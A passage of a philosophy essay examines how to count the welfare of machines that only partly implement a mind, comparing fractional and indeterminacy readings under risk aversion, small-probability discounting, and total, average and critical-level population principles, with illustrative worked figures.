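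If we give thresholds of 0.4 or lower 40% of the weight, the weighted average of 0 and −100,000 is −40,000, the same as the fractional total. An epistemicist who thinks all thresholds are equally likely gets the same figure. But for the epistemicist, either all the machines are in pain or none are, so the actual total is either −100,000 or 0, and having more machines doesn't make the outcome any more predictable. If each machine had a separate 0.4 chance of being in pain, the number in pain would be between about 370 and 430 in 95% of cases, and the total would be close to −40,000.

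Someone averse to risk will therefore treat the two cases differently. Suppose the laboratory can avoid running the machines only by letting 450 people suffer pains worth −100 each, a sure loss of 45,000. On the fractional reading, running the machines is better, and an epistemicist who cares only about expected welfare would agree. But suppose another epistemicist gives large losses extra weight by squaring them. In thousands, the sure loss counts as 45² = 2,025, and a 0.4 chance of losing 100,000 counts as 0.4 × 100² = 4,000, so she should let the people suffer. She should accept a sure loss of up to about 63,000 to avoid running the machines. That seems hard on the people, who are definitely in pain, and some will take it as a reason not to be averse to risk when adding up welfare.

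The meaning of risk aversion is less clear for a supervaluationist, because her weights aren't probabilities and so she isn't running a risk in the ordinary sense. She might still dislike options whose value is indeterminate over such a wide range, but this would be a new kind of preference and would need its own defence.

The range of possible totals is narrower if the machines differ in their degree of implementation. Suppose the laboratory builds 1,000 machines whose degrees are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the admissible thresholds run from 0.35 to 0.65. Between 350 and 650 of the machines then have an experience, so the total is between −35,000 and −65,000. If all 1,000 machines had a degree of 0.5, the total would be either 0 or −100,000. The fractional total is about −50,000 in both cases.

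Correlation also matters to people who ignore very small risks. Sebo and Long describe a being with a 1 in 40 chance of mattering, and an action with a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The combined chance is 1 in 1,600, which someone who ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 could disregard. With 1,000 such beings whose risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one is about 46%, which nobody should disregard. With 1,000 identical machines that would all be harmed or all be unharmed, the chance is still 1 in 1,600, so the same person could disregard it even though 1,000 beings might suffer. The expected number of victims is 0.625 in both cases. A rule for ignoring small probabilities therefore protects identical machines less than a varied group of beings.

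The readings differ most about huge numbers of machines that barely implement a mind. On the fractional reading, a million machines with a degree of 0.001 have a total welfare of −100,000, the same as 1,000 machines in full pain. On the indeterminate reading, their total is definitely 0 if no threshold below 0.2 is admissible. This disagreement is mostly theoretical for machines with very poor gates, which would almost never complete a run without a mistake, but it could matter in practice for machines that broadcast information to only a few of their processes.

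### Whether a fraction of a pain is less bad

Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. This is a good reason to treat 1,000 identical machines alike. But it conflicts with the figure of −40 if, as Bostrom holds, 0.4 of a pain feels exactly like a whole one. The test machine and a machine with perfect gates would then deserve equal weight, so the test machine's pain would count as −100, and 1,000 copies would have a total welfare of −100,000.

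Bostrom could answer that the principle gives equal weight to each whole subject, and that the test machine contains only 0.4 of one. Tomasik accepts that his principle assumes we already know how many of "you" there are, which is in dispute when someone slides an insulator into a computer's wires. In 2016 he called the principle slightly inadequate, partly because it doesn't define what counts as an instance of a given brain. We therefore can't use it to show that the test machine deserves full weight until we have decided whether the machine counts as one instance, part of one or none.

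### Totals, averages and critical levels

The choice between the readings also affects how we compare populations. Suppose there are 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, and someone adds 100 machines. Each machine would have a welfare of 2 if it fully implemented its program, but its degree of implementation is only 0.5. We assume that the machines make no difference to the people, that both groups' welfare is on the same scale, and that a machine with no experience isn't a subject at all. (The example and its arithmetic are again illustrative and come from no published source.)

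On the fractional reading, we could count each machine as half a subject whose welfare is 2, which fits Bostrom's idea that less of an experience is like fewer people having it. Or we could count it as one whole subject whose welfare is 1, on the grounds that someone is definitely there.

| | People only | Machines as half-subjects | Machines as whole subjects with half the welfare | Indeterminacy reading |
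|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 or 1,200 |
| Average welfare | 10 | 7.33 | 5.5 | 10 or 6 |
| What the machines add, with a critical level of 3 | – | −50 | −200 | 0 or −100 |

One hundred half-subjects with 1 unit of welfare each have the same total welfare as 50 whole subjects with 2 units each, which is 100 units. On the indeterminacy reading, the 100 machines add either nothing or 2 units each, for a total of 200.

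The average also depends on how many subjects we count. If each machine counts as half a subject, there are 150 subjects and the average is 1,100 ÷ 150, or about 7.33. If each machine counts as a whole subject, there are 200 and the average is 1,100 ÷ 200 = 5.5. On the indeterminacy reading, the average is 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 if the machines have no experience and 1,200 ÷ 200 = 6 if they do. Wrongly counting machines without experience as subjects with a welfare of 0 would lower the average from 10 to 5.

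On a critical-level principle, adding a subject makes things better only if its welfare is above a set level, here 3, so we subtract 3 from each subject's welfare before summing. The machines contribute 50 × (2 − 3) = −50 if they count as half-subjects, and 100 × (1 − 3) = −200 if they count as whole subjects with half the welfare. On the indeterminacy reading, they contribute 100 × (2 − 3) = −100 if they have experience and nothing if they don't.

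Strangely, if the machines count as whole subjects, they contribute −200, which is worse than the −100 they would contribute with perfect gates. As the gates get worse, their contribution approaches 100 × (0 − 3) = −300, then jumps to 0 when the last trace of experience disappears. The average similarly falls towards 5 and then jumps to 10. The point of introducing fractions was to avoid such jumps. Counting the machines as fractions of subjects avoids them, because the number of subjects then shrinks along with the amount of experience. Someone who accepts the fractional reading therefore has good reason to count subjects this way too.

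Weighting the thresholds no longer guarantees agreement with the fractional reading. If we give equal weight to the machines having an experience and to their not having one, the total is 1,100 and their contribution above the critical level is −50, the same as for half-subjects. But average welfare is 10 without the machines and 6 with them, which gives a weighted average of 8, while the fractional reading gives 7.33. The results differ because the average principle divides by the number of subjects, which is also indeterminate. Dividing the weighted total of 1,100 by the weighted number of subjects, 150, would give 7.33, but neither 1,100 nor 150 is correct on any threshold.

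Sometimes we can choose without settling whether the machines feel anything. Someone who cares about total welfare can favor adding them, because doing so raises the total on some thresholds and lowers it on none. Someone who cares about average welfare or accepts the critical level of 3 can reject adding them, because the result is worse on some thresholds and better on none. But if the machines also lowered the people's total welfare by 150, someone who cares about the total could no longer choose this way, because the total would be either 850 or 1,050, compared with 1,000 if nobody built the machines.

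All of these figures depend on where the welfare scale's zero point is. The Global Priorities Institute points out that we need a meaningful zero point to say whether a life is good or bad overall, and that researchers have trouble locating it even for humans. Its location matters more when we count fractions of subjects, because halving makes a good life worth less but a bad life less bad. Suppose we have overestimated the machines' welfare by 3 points, so that a fully working machine would have a welfare of −1. The 100 machines, counted as half-subjects, would then lower total welfare by 50 instead of raising it by 100, and giving them better gates would lower it further.
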